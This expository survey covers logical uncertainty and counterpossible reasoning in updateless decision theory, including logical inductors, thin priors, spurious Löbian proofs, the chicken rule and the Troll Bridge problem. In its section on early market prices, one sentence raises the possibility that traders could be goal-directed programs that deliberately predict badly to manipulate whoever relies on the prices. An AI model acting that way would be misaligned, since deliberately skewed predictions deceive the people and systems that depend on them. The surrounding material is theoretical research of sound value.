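Probability theory deals with a different kind of ignorance, the kind that observation can resolve. Suppose someone knows which algorithm a computer is running but not what it will print. If she hasn't seen the input, she has to observe something, and she can then use Bayes' theorem to revise her beliefs. If she knows the input but hasn't had time to work through the algorithm, she can find the answer just by thinking, and the theory doesn't cover that change in her beliefs.

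The usual argument for the axioms leads to the same requirement. Ramsey and de Finetti argued that a bookmaker can sell a set of bets with a guaranteed loss, known as a Dutch book, to anyone whose probabilities break the rules. But someone who accepts even odds on the parity of a distant digit faces a guaranteed loss against any bookmaker who has calculated it. To be safe, she would have to know every mathematical fact that a bookmaker might know. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to I. J. Good in 1950. Later writers proposed enforcing the rule about implications only after somebody has proved the implication. This allows uncertainty about the digit but doesn't specify what the probability should be before then, which an updateless agent needs to know.

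### Sampling consistent theories

In *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), Demski proposed generating whole theories at random. A program draws sentences one after another from a grammar in which short sentences are more likely than long ones. It discards any sentence that contradicts those it has already kept, keeps the rest, and continues forever. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the program eventually keeps it.

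A theorem can't contradict a consistent list, so the program never discards it, and in an endless series of draws it eventually comes up. Every theorem therefore has probability 1. Once the axioms of arithmetic are on the list, this includes the correct statement about the parity of each digit of pi. The finished prior assigns probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 only to sentences that the axioms leave undecided, such as the consistency of PA.

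Nobody can run this program, because there is no general method for checking that a list of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation allows t steps for each check. It builds a list until the sentence in question or its negation appears, records which one appeared, and starts again with a larger t. As t grows, the share of lists that contain the sentence approaches its prior probability. When t is too small to find a statement's proof, the approximation treats the statement like one that has no proof.

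*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) opens with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi. The sentences "it is even" and "it is odd" are about equally long. If t steps are too few to calculate the digit, the program keeps whichever sentence it draws first, so each has a probability of about ½. The probability of "it is a 7" depends more on t. If the search is too short even to establish that a digit can't be both 3 and 7, each of the ten values is ruled out only by its own negation, so each gets about ½ and the ten probabilities add up to about 5. A slightly longer search leaves exactly one value on each list, and since the ten sentences have nearly the same length, each gets roughly 1/10. Once t is large enough to calculate the digit, one of the probabilities approaches 1 and the other nine approach 0.

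This 1/10 comes from the lengths of the sentences, not from evidence about pi. Paul Christiano noticed that the method goes wrong when there is such evidence, and Hahn works through an example in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. Suppose that 100 statements are logically unrelated, and that the program has already accepted the sentence "exactly 90 of them are true". (Hahn uses 10¹⁰⁰ statements, but 100 are enough to show the effect.) A sensible reasoner would give each statement a probability of 0.9. The program instead accepts each statement or its negation with equal chance until it has accepted ten negations. This takes about 20 statements, after which it has to accept the other 80. The average probability is 0.9, as it should be, but the program tends to draw the shortest statements first, so their probabilities are about 0.5. In effect, this prior makes short statements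 more likely than others to be exceptions to any general trend. An agent that used it would probably misjudge Garrabrant's tower of 2s, which has a very short description, even if the agent had accepted Benford's law.

### Opinions about a limited pool of sentences

Hahn's note comes from a workshop in December 2013, where Christiano, Hahn and others tried a different starting point. They imagined a mathematician with a finite memory who assigns probabilities only to the sentences in a set S. Her probabilities have to be consistent with a proof only if every line of it is in S. If S contains "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" but not the steps of the calculation, she can give each of those sentences a probability of ½. The group also wanted her probabilities to be quick to update, to converge as S grows, and to follow known frequencies like the 90% above. The workshop produced several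 ideas but no complete proposal.

Christiano's report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* followed in 2014. According to its abstract, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) reprints, the main technical difficulty is to relax logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner without losing the ability to make useful inferences. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* gives a simplified version of the method in four steps:

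1. Choose a limited pool of sentences, together with their negations.
2. Impose consistency conditions that a program can check quickly. For example, a sentence and its double negation must have the same probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1.
3. Give every sentence a starting weight, which is larger for shorter sentences.
4. Of all the assignments of probabilities that meet the conditions, take the one closest to the starting weights. Christiano measures closeness by cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts draws from another.

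For the parity of a distant digit, the second step mostly determines the result. The probabilities of "even" and "odd" must add up to 1, and the two have no relevant difference, so each gets ½. The starting weights matter only when there are several alternatives of different lengths. The post's author accepts that the weights are useful for learning from examples but asks what information could show that longer sentences really are less likely. Once the whole calculation of the digit is added to the pool, the consistency conditions force the probabilities to 0 and 1.

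The pool's one real attraction for an updateless agent is that it turns what the agent has not yet worked out into a list that a designer could write down. But the designer still has to decide what goes on the list. A fixed probability of ½ also doesn't determine when the agent may calculate the digit, which the agent should do if somebody offers it a plain bet.

### Weights on inconsistent theories

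*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from September 2013, records discussions of that last problem. The participants first tried to build theories one axiom at a time, checking only for short contradictions. This can get stuck, because a theory with no short contradiction may gain one whether A or not-A is added next. They then tried scoring each complete theory by the share of consistency requirements it meets. To find what a supposition implies, one would look at the highest-scoring theories that contain it. But some theories with a perfect score contain PA and assert its consistency, while others contain PA and deny it, so PA implied both under this definition.

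Their third attempt used random proofs. It gives equal weight to two theories, PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of them is inconsistent, but most of its absurd theorems have no short proof. A program generates random proofs in both theories, with short proofs more likely than long ones, and discards the invalid ones. To evaluate an action, it uses only proofs that end in "if the agent does this, the payoff is u" for some number u. The probability of each payoff is the share of these proofs that end in that value of u.

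A proof that exploits the contradiction must also establish the true parity, so such proofs are long and rare. In the mugging, nearly all proofs about paying therefore give −$100 in one theory and $10,000 in the other. If these proofs are equally common in both theories, paying is worth about $4,950.

The agent still mishandles the plain bet. Suppose a stranger offers it a bet that wins $3 if the digit is even and loses $1 if it is odd. With half the weight on each theory, accepting is worth $1, so the agent accepts at once, although it would do better to calculate the digit first. In the notes' remedy, called UDT1.5 and adapted from Dai's UDT 2, the agent chooses a program to run instead of an action. The program "calculate the digit and accept if it is even" wins $3 in the theory where the digit is even and loses nothing in the other. It is worth $1.50, so the agent runs it. In a mugging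 where Omega alters the calculation, "pay" remains the best program.

This agent handles both the mugging and the bet, but the theorist still has to supply the theories and their weights by hand.

### The logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues first defined a standard that any good sequence of beliefs should meet, then proved that an algorithm can meet it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents their work as one way to assign probabilities to statements that an agent has neither proved nor disproved.

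Logical induction treats beliefs as prices in a market. On each day n, every sentence of arithmetic has a price between $0 and $1. A share in the sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of ½. A theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that PA proves in at most n characters.

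A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at each day's prices and works out its orders for day n in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader's holdings have a value under each way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all labellings, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market is a logical inductor if no trader exploits it.

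Suppose, for example, that a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem prover publishes the sentence, the trader can lose at most the finite sum it has spent. After that, every share is certain to be worth $1 and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

Logical induction weakens de Finetti's standard. It requires only that no fast program can win an unlimited amount against the inductor while risking a limited amount. A bookmaker who has spent years calculating one digit can still win a bet against it.

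This is enough to determine probabilities for distant digits of pi. A polynomial-time trader can calculate the nth digit by day n, so the worked example in *Logical Induction* uses digits much further out. Its nth sentence is "the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that even Ack(4, 4) is far beyond the reach of any computer. The example assumes that the 7s among these digits follow no pattern a trader could use, meaning that a tenth of the sentences are true in every infinite selection a trader could make, even with the help of the market's prices.

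Suppose that, again and again, the nth sentence costs only 5 cents on day n. A trader could buy a share each time, and about a tenth of the shares would eventually pay $1, for an average profit of 5 cents per share bought. By waiting for old shares to pay out before buying many new ones, the trader could limit its risk while its profits grew without bound. Since no trader can do this to a logical inductor, the price can't keep falling below 10 cents by any fixed margin. The same argument, with a trader who sells shares, rules out prices that are too high. The price of the nth sentence on day n therefore approaches 10 cents, and the price for the parity of the same digits approaches 50 cents.

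Here the 10% reflects how often 7s occur, so the market could learn Benford's frequencies for leading digits by the same process. It also learns how sentences are related. The prices of the ten possible values of a digit come to total about $1 long before the theorem prover reaches that digit. Once it does, one price goes to $1 and the others to zero. In the limit, the prices satisfy the axioms of probability.

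The algorithm that meets the standard lists all the polynomial-time traders and lets one more of them into the market each day. It runs the kth trader with every possible budget of b dollars, gives each version a weight of 2^(−k−b), and blocks trades that could lose more than the budget. It then searches for prices at which these traders together can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because the size of a trader's order must vary continuously with the price. Without this requirement, the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" could have no stable price, because everyone would buy it below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, when it is false.

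### The universal inductor

A logical inductor learns from published theorems and from the traders' calculations. In a variant, the universal inductor, the list of theorems is empty. On each day it is a probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s, and no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. To apply it to arithmetic, one matches each position in the string with a sentence, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and conditions on the axioms of PA. Conditioning the same distribution on the axioms of ZFC gives probabilities for statements about sets.

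This looks like an improvement for an updateless agent, because the inductor starts without any mathematics and the theorist can see exactly which axioms go in. One might expect such an inductor to stay uncertain about a digit of pi until someone conditioned it on the answer.

In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen explains why it doesn't. If we condition a universal inductor on enough of PA to define pi, its probability on day 10 that the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi is 0 will be around 50% at best. On day 10¹⁰⁰, the probability will be close to 0 or 1, depending on the actual digit. The axioms are the same, but by then the traders have had time to calculate the digit, and their trades have moved the price.

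### Why an early day of the market is not enough

An updateless agent could use the prices from some early day as its permanent prior. But the theorems about logical inductors guarantee very little about any particular day. If a price approaches 10 cents, then for any margin of error there is a day after which the price stays within that margin. That day may be extremely late, and no program could compute such a day for every provable sentence.

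No program can compute, for every provable sentence and any chosen distance from $1, a deadline by which the sentence's price will be within that distance for good. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable in PA, which no program can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day past the deadline on which the price was still too low. One search would have to succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence always settles below $1.

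Early prices can even be absurd. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on day 23, since one bad day gives a trader only a finite profit. The definition therefore doesn't constrain the prices on any single day. An agent that froze its beliefs on day 23 would assign zero probability to an odd digit. A sensibly built algorithm would presumably do better, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. A reply to Benson-Tilsen's post adds that some traders might be programs with their own goals that deliberately predict badly to influence whoever relies on the prices.

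*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) provides a guarantee that holds from the first day for a related problem, prediction in settings with several agents. It constructs a predictor that it calls a universal inductor, in a different sense of the term. However many observations this predictor has made, its total loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the true environment by at most the length, in bits, of the shortest description of a program that generates the environment. This keeps its early predictions from being arbitrarily bad in a simple environment. But the construction relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the device. An agent with such a device could ask it for any digit of pi, so the logical coin would again have only one branch.

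Even with excellent prices from the start, the agent would have to choose a day on which to fix them as its prior. If it chooses day 10, it still gives the digit a probability of ½, so it will pay, but it also knows very little about where its other policies lead. If it waits until day 10¹⁰⁰ to learn more, its prior will already include the digit, and it will refuse to pay.

Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the calculation, the agent weighs money in the even world against money in the odd world, but afterwards it gives the odd world no weight. The earlier agent therefore has different aims from the later one and a reason to restrict the later one's choices. With an ordinary coin, a fixed prior prevents this conflict. But in a logical inductor, the results of calculations enter the beliefs directly, through trades that can't be separated out afterwards,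 so more thinking is itself an update. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* had already argued that an agent that bets on digits of pi and wants to remain reflectively consistent seems to need a logical prior that never changes.

### Beliefs that leave room for every result

The ideal is a set of early beliefs in which every possible result of later computation already has its place. Let X be a computation that the agent has not yet run and that will return 0 or 1. The early beliefs P should give a probability to each result and, for each result, a sensible view of everything else. Running X would then only tell the agent which of the two views to use. For any sentence φ and either result x,

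belief in φ after X returns x = P(φ | X = x),

where P stays fixed from the beginning. An ordinary prior meets this condition for a coin toss. For a digit of pi, P has to include a detailed and reasonable view of a case that arithmetic excludes, and the agent has to construct that view without finding out which case it is. A universal inductor does not supply this. If X has finished by day n and returned 0, Benson-Tilsen notes, the prices on day n give no reasonable answer about what they would have been had X returned 1.

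Benson-Tilsen calls beliefs of the right kind a thin prior. An agent should be able to compute a thin prior more and more precisely without bringing in new logical facts. The prior must still contain enough information to predict the consequences of different policies, and it must use the results of computations when the agent supplies them. It may include some mathematical facts from the start. The agent will then refuse to pay in muggings that depend on those facts, which Benson-Tilsen considers acceptable because only facts the agent learns later cause the instability.

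The prior could be a rule, rather than a single probability distribution, that takes any supposed set of results and returns the agent's best guess about a world with those results. If the guesses always agree with the formula above, the rule amounts to one fixed distribution. But Benson-Tilsen also allows rules that break the formula, because supposing that a computation returned 1 may differ from learning that it did, just as intervening on a variable in a causal graph differs from observing it.

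A simpler option is a "small" prior, a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide what to compute next. Policy selection is close to this. An agent with a small prior is stable, but rather trivially so, because it keeps doing whatever seemed best at one moment. An outsider can infer little from this about what the agent will do without understanding the original beliefs well.

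In ordinary probability, the maximum-entropy distribution uses all the given information and adds none. A thin prior would be its counterpart for the results of computations. Benson-Tilsen is not sure that there is a single correct thin prior, because what would follow if a calculation had come out differently may depend partly on human judgment. The person who replied to the post agrees, but thinks it should still be possible to find a prior that is at least not actively bad.

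## Supposing what is provably false

A prior over the digits of pi assigns a probability to the 10,000th digit being odd, but it does not describe what would happen if that digit were odd. An updateless agent needs that description too, as Garrabrant's agent did when it supposed that the tower of 2s began with an odd digit. The 10,000th digit is even, so no world in which arithmetic holds can serve as a model of the odd case.

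The agent's own choice raises the same difficulty, even in problems without a logical coin. A deterministic program returns only one output for a given input. If it returns "one box", then "it returns two boxes" is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Yet to choose sensibly, the program must evaluate what would happen if it returned "two boxes". Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible, and a deterministic agent seems to need at least one for every decision.

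### Whether any counterpossible is false

On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when, among the possible worlds where A holds, C holds in those most like ours. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds to make the conditional false, so it is trivially true.

*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates this with Thomas Hobbes, who thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible. Most people would call "if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" false and "if Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" true, but on the standard account both are true. Timothy Williamson accepts this result because it keeps the logic of conditionals strong. It is a serious problem for decision theory, however, because an agent that takes only one box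 could not rank its options if "if I took both boxes, I would get a billion dollars" and "if I took both boxes, I would get nothing" were both true of it.

Daniel Nolan holds that some counterpossibles are false. He adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and stipulates that every possible world is more like ours than any impossible world is. Conditionals with possible suppositions then keep their truth values, while the truth of those with impossible suppositions depends on what happens in the nearest impossible worlds.

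Huang and Wen divide the impossible worlds further. Gold has atomic number 79, and on a common view it could not have had any other. Someone who supposes that gold had atomic number 50 can still use ordinary logic to conclude that it would be a metal. Huang and Wen therefore place such cases in worlds where classical logic holds, and put outright contradictions in other worlds, where any set of sentences may be true. A selection function picks the worlds relevant to each supposition. In an extension of their system, it must always pick at least one, because a conditional would again be trivially true if no worlds were picked.

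This prevents a contradiction from implying everything, but it does not determine whether Omega pays if the digit is odd. That depends on the selection function, which is part of the model, and the logic only limits which functions are allowed. False arithmetic also fits the division awkwardly. A world where the 10,000th digit is odd need not contain an obvious contradiction, but if it keeps both the axioms of PA and the ordinary rules of proof, a long enough calculation will produce one. Avoiding that contradiction means giving up some of the axioms or rules, and the logic doesn't specify which.

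Still, people seem to have sensible opinions about such cases. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. People can reason about how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP, and their reasoning would seem just as good after somebody proved that P ≠ NP. In formal logic, though, all consequences of a falsehood are equally valid.

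### The missing rule for the graph

Functional decision theory relies on judgments of this kind. The agent imagines that her decision function has a different output, changes everything that depends on that output, and holds everything else fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies a calculator's display, what the scribe writes depends on the calculator in this sense. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

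These examples are easy because everyone knows how calculators and scribes work. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general test for the relation, and they call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They also consider avoiding counterpossibles by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which seems possible. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor has predicted the output of her actual function. For the prediction to match her act, she has to imagine that the predictor made its forecast as if her actual function behaved like the new one, and that is the original counterpossible.

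A graph for this kind of reasoning needs a node for the agent's algorithm. A fully detailed description of the world contains only transistors or atoms, so someone must decide which of them implement the algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein point out that there is also no rule for passing a change from one algorithm's node to the others. Setting the agent's node to "cooperate" clearly affects any program that copies the agent. It is much less clear what happens to a program whose output correlates with the agent's but which never refers to it, or to another player who decides by consulting a rough model of the agent. In an ordinary causal graph, an experimenter can test an arrow by changing one variable and watching the next, but that test is impossible here because nobody can change an algorithm's output while leaving the algorithm as it is.

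Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians who don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true can reason about what would follow if it were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. But this comparison covers only suppositions that the reasoner can't yet refute. An agent that can prove what it will do is more like a mathematician who has a proof of the conjecture and still wants to suppose it false. Their stronger reply is that the agent doesn't need a theory of all counterpossibles and only needs to know how this predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm had a different output.

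### The choice between $5 and $10

Proof search was meant to supply such answers without a graph, but it can fail even on a problem with no predictor at all.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) considers a world that pays $5 if the agent takes the action *five* and $10 if it takes *ten*. The agent knows its own code and the world's. For each action, it goes through the possible payoffs u in a fixed order and uses a halting oracle, as in Slepnev's model, to find the first u for which "if I take this action, I get u dollars" is provable. It then takes the action with the highest u found.

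Suppose the agent tries $5 first for *five* and $0 first for *ten*. The following argument can be carried out inside PA.

1. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes *five*.
2. PA then also proves that the agent does not take *ten*.
3. In formal logic, a conditional with a false supposition is true. So PA proves "if the agent takes *ten*, it gets $0".
4. The agent tries $0 first for *ten*, so it records $0. For *five* it records $5.
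5. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes *five*.

So if PA proves that the agent takes *five*, the agent takes *five*. PA proves this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent takes *five*. PA is sound, so the agent does take *five* and leaves with $5.

Every step of this spurious proof is valid. "If the agent takes *ten*, it gets $0" is true because the agent does not take *ten*, and the agent does not take *ten* because it relies on that sentence. Step 4 requires PA to prove the order in which the agent searches, since otherwise PA could not derive from the existence of a proof that the agent will act on that proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that, with two actions and no ties, such an agent takes the worse action exactly when the first value it tries for the better action is lower than both the worse action's true payoff and the first value it tries for the worse action.

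Two years earlier, Slepnev, posting as cousin_it (2012), had described a concrete example of failure in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. An agent receives a proof from a separate search program, checks it, and takes whatever action the proof shows to be best. The search program looks only for a proof of one sentence: "if the agent takes *five*, it gets $5, and if it does not take *five*, it gets at most $5." If the program finds a proof, the agent takes *five*. The first half of the sentence is then true by the rules of the world, and the second half is true because its supposition is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable. The agent checks the proof, finds no mistake, and takes $5.

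This search program is malicious, but Slepnev warns that a badly behaved one could arise by accident. If the world runs a long, irrelevant calculation before paying out the $10, the genuine proof that *ten* is better has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof can ignore it. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

A theorist could give the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that no one, including the agent, can prove that it won't take *ten*. A reader proposed something similar under Slepnev's post, and Slepnev replied with Newcomb's problem, where one copy of the agent makes the prediction and another makes the choice. If a single random source controls both copies, the theorist has in effect told the agent where its copies are. With separate sources, a random act carries no information about the prediction,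 and the agent still has to work out how the two are logically connected.

Randomness can also make the agent consider the wrong scenario. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that takes the best action only when cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged and should pay a good deal to have itself reset. The randomness makes the conditional probability well defined, but that probability reflects the damage that led to the action, and the agent needs to know the action's effects.

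### Taking the action one has proved one won't take

The usual fix is the chicken rule described earlier, under which an agent immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take. If PA is sound, it then contains no proof that the agent takes *five*, and the agent finds only the true payoffs.

Benson-Tilsen proves that this class of agents has essentially no other remedy. To guarantee the best action in every such world, the agent's search must begin, for each action, with a value at least as high as any payoff the world could give. A proof that the agent won't take *ten* would then lead it to record that high value for *ten* and take it, so the search order has the same effect as the rule. Agents that go through the outcomes from best to worst get this protection without a separate rule.

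The rule limits the agent's self-knowledge, since the agent is safe only as long as PA can't prove what it will do. Benson-Tilsen finds this unappealing and doesn't know whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep the rule. The proof also relies on the halting oracle, which no computer can have. An agent that reasons with probabilities could follow a similar rule and take any action to which it assigns probability zero, but in one framework for probabilities over logical theories, this may only make the action's probability infinitesimal instead of zero.

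The rule also protects only an agent's reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein apply the search to a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High" yields 3, "Med" yields 2 and "Low" yields 1. PA proves that the program does not return "Med", and therefore that if it returns "Med", it gets 3. If the search considers "Med" before "High", it selects "Med" as the best action. In their longer paper, they ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for it to choose "High".

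A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* at first thought that the rule had solved a long-standing problem, because it turns one theory of the world into a consistent theory for each action. The reader later found the result less interesting. Replacing every copy of the agent with an equivalent program that the theory can't analyse would have much the same effect, but finding all the copies is the hard part.

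The consistent theories can also be strange. The agent will in fact take *ten*. If it had taken *five*, one explanation that PA can't exclude is that PA proved it would not, and the rule then made it do so. In that case PA would have proved a falsehood. Supposing a different action may therefore lead the agent to suppose that its own logic is unsound, and a payoff can be made to depend on that.

### Troll Bridge

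*Troll Bridge* presents such a problem and credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10, or take a worse route, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the basic version, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing when PA is inconsistent.

```
def world():
    if agent() == "cross":
        return -10 if PA_is_inconsistent else 10
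    return 0
```

PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. Take a simple agent that crosses if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", and otherwise stays off the bridge. The following argument about this agent can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10".
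4. PA can verify that this proof exists, and so can prove that the agent crosses.
5. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10 and that it gets −10, so PA is inconsistent.
6. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

Steps 2 to 6 show that if PA proves that crossing leads to −10 (the first supposition), then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent stays off the bridge.

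An agent that acts only on proofs can defend its decision not to cross, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. But the agent also proves that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, which is harder to defend. One would expect it to be unsure what would happen, since crossing can't affect whether PA is consistent.

An agent that uses probabilities makes a plain mistake. It assigns probability zero to everything that PA refutes. If it assigns probability zero to crossing or to staying, it takes that action at once, which is a form of the chicken rule. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value and stays if they are equal. This troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10 and the agent crosses. The expected value of crossing is then −10, which is less than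 the 0 from staying, so only the rule can have made the agent cross, and the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10.

If the agent had assigned a 1% chance to an explosion, crossing would have been worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But because of the proof, the agent cannot weigh the risk. It would give up 10 points to avoid an explosion even if the explosion made it lose only a millionth of a point.

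Experience doesn't reliably help. Suppose the agent sometimes crosses at random to find out what happens, and the troll punishes random crossings. According to *Troll Bridge*, which omits the proof, an agent using a logical inductor may cross profitably for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is safe, and then discover the Löb argument and stop. Policy selection fails here too. A simple learner that never reasons about proofs can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

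An early objection was that the argument depends on what the agent does when its search finds nothing. That is true of any particular agent, but the troll's rule can be changed to match. A more serious objection is that the agent's reasoning is sound. The agent reasons that if it crossed, it would have proved that crossing is good and therefore that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can prove, so the bridge would blow up. The post's author answered with the example of a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the mate, so she should not make the move. Her reasoning is circular if she thinks the move is poor only because she expects to bungle what follows.

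In the discussion, the author conceded that the agent that acts only on proofs may not be making this mistake. It never takes risks, so it has a prior reason to think crossing would indicate insanity. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. This distinction seems right, and the more important half of the result, about the probabilistic agent, still holds.

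Another reader distinguished two uses of the conditional. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its reasoning has failed and expect an explosion. The agent, which is still deciding whether to cross, shouldn't use its own action as evidence in this way. Causal decision theorists make the same objection to evidential theory in the smoking lesion problem, and the author has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". The chicken rule stops the agent from falling for spurious proofs like the one that cost it $5, but an agent with the rule refuses to cross a safe bridge. A repair would have to avoid both failures.

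### Judging a supposition by the length of proofs

Garrabrant proposed a test that needs no special rule for the agent. He conjectured that if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not-ψ", then ψ is a genuine consequence of supposing φ. The idea is that a proof of a genuine consequence follows the workings of the world, while a proof of a spurious one has to go through a refutation of φ. A comment under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had already warned that changing the formal system to lengthen some proofs could defeat such tests.

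Eisenstat invented the mathematics of Troll Bridge to refute this conjecture. In the version given in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other pays 5. The agent takes the first action only if PA proves that it pays 10. By an argument much like the one above, PA proves that the first action pays 0, and it has no proof that it doesn't. Garrabrant's test therefore implies that if the agent had taken the first action, it would have received 0 and PA would have been inconsistent, whereas intuitively it would have received 10 and PA would have been consistent.

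Limiting the agent's search to proofs of length at most n doesn't help. There is then a proof that the first action yields 10, but it must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise find it and take that action. The length of the misleading proof grows only with the logarithm of n.

The counterexample also shows that the error is to infer from the agent's action that the proof search must have succeeded, when the search is what causes the action. An intervention in a causal graph blocks such inferences from effect to cause, but nobody has found an equivalent operation for proofs.

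*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to rescue the idea by adding axioms that we believe but PA can't prove, such as the consistency of PA. Together with the false supposition, these axioms are inconsistent and prove everything, but some conclusions take much longer to prove than others. In Eisenstat's example, a payoff of 10 follows in a few steps from "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes the first action", whereas a payoff of 0 requires Gödel's theorem, so the test now gives the intuitive answer. An update to the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

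The revised test also can't give clear answers about a supposition that leads quickly to a contradiction. The post's author thinks unclear answers may be right in some cases. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, because its proof is long, but much less about what would follow if a simple sum came out wrong. Yet before Russell's paradox, mathematicians reasoned quite coherently about sets from axioms that led quickly to a contradiction nobody had noticed.

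*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into a market like the logical inductor's. Ordinary conditional probabilities serve badly here, because an inductor soon gives false sentences extremely low prices, and traders can then distort the conditional probabilities at almost no cost. The post's first attempt at valuing a sentence φ under an impossible supposition A is

(length of the shortest contradiction from A and φ) ÷ (length of the shortest contradiction from A alone).

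Suppose A is "the 10,000th digit of pi is odd" and refuting it takes a million steps. The sentence "the digit is 4" contradicts A within, say, ten steps, so its value is 0.00001. "The digit is 7" may not shorten the refutation, in which case its value is 1. But a sentence unrelated to pi and its denial can both get a value of 1. The post therefore adds conditions, including that the values of a sentence and its denial add up to 1 and that the value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

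Values that meet these conditions aren't always probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of four events must happen, and that for every group of one, two or three of them, the sentence "one of these events happens" has a value of ½. The values for the four groups of three add up to 2, but probabilities would add up to 3, since each event belongs to three of those groups. An agent would need a further rule to turn such values into weights for calculating expected utilities. The author had not proved that values meeting all the conditions always exist, and Eisenstat's objection to proof length seems to apply to these values too.

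### Keeping the agent ignorant only of its action

A less drastic idea is to hide from the agent only what it is about to do. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* starts from a logical inductor's prices on an early day, before those prices indicate which action the agent will take. Both actions still have appreciable probabilities, so the agent can condition on either. But the early prices also lack much other information.

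Suppose that some rounds of Newcomb's problem carry a bonus for two-boxing, and that only the later market can tell which rounds these are. The agent would like to combine its later knowledge of the bonus with its earlier ignorance of its own choice. Let X be the fact about the bonus. If, by the early prices, X reveals nothing about the agent's action, the value of an action a can be

Σ P_late(X = x) × E_early[payoff | action = a, X = x],

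where the sum runs over the possible values x. The early market supplies the consequences of each action, and the later market supplies the probabilities of the facts.

X is usually evidence about the agent's action. For example, an agent that knows about a large bonus will probably two-box. The post therefore replaces X with a blurred version that keeps as much information as possible while remaining independent of the action. This resembles differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing facts about any one person.

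The post's author later noted major flaws. The theorem and the examples work only if the blurring maximises a different measure of information from the one in the post, and they depend heavily on the choice of X. The theorist must also tell the agent which early day to use. To choose X, someone has to decide which facts should stay fixed when the agent's action changes, but a rule for drawing the graph was supposed to determine that.

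### Whether a predictor can alter a single digit

All these repairs assume that a right answer exists. Soares and Fallenstein were unsure of this, and asked which laws of logic an algorithm would break if it returned something other than what it does return. Appel argues in *Doubts about Updatelessness* that counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi has no clean answer.

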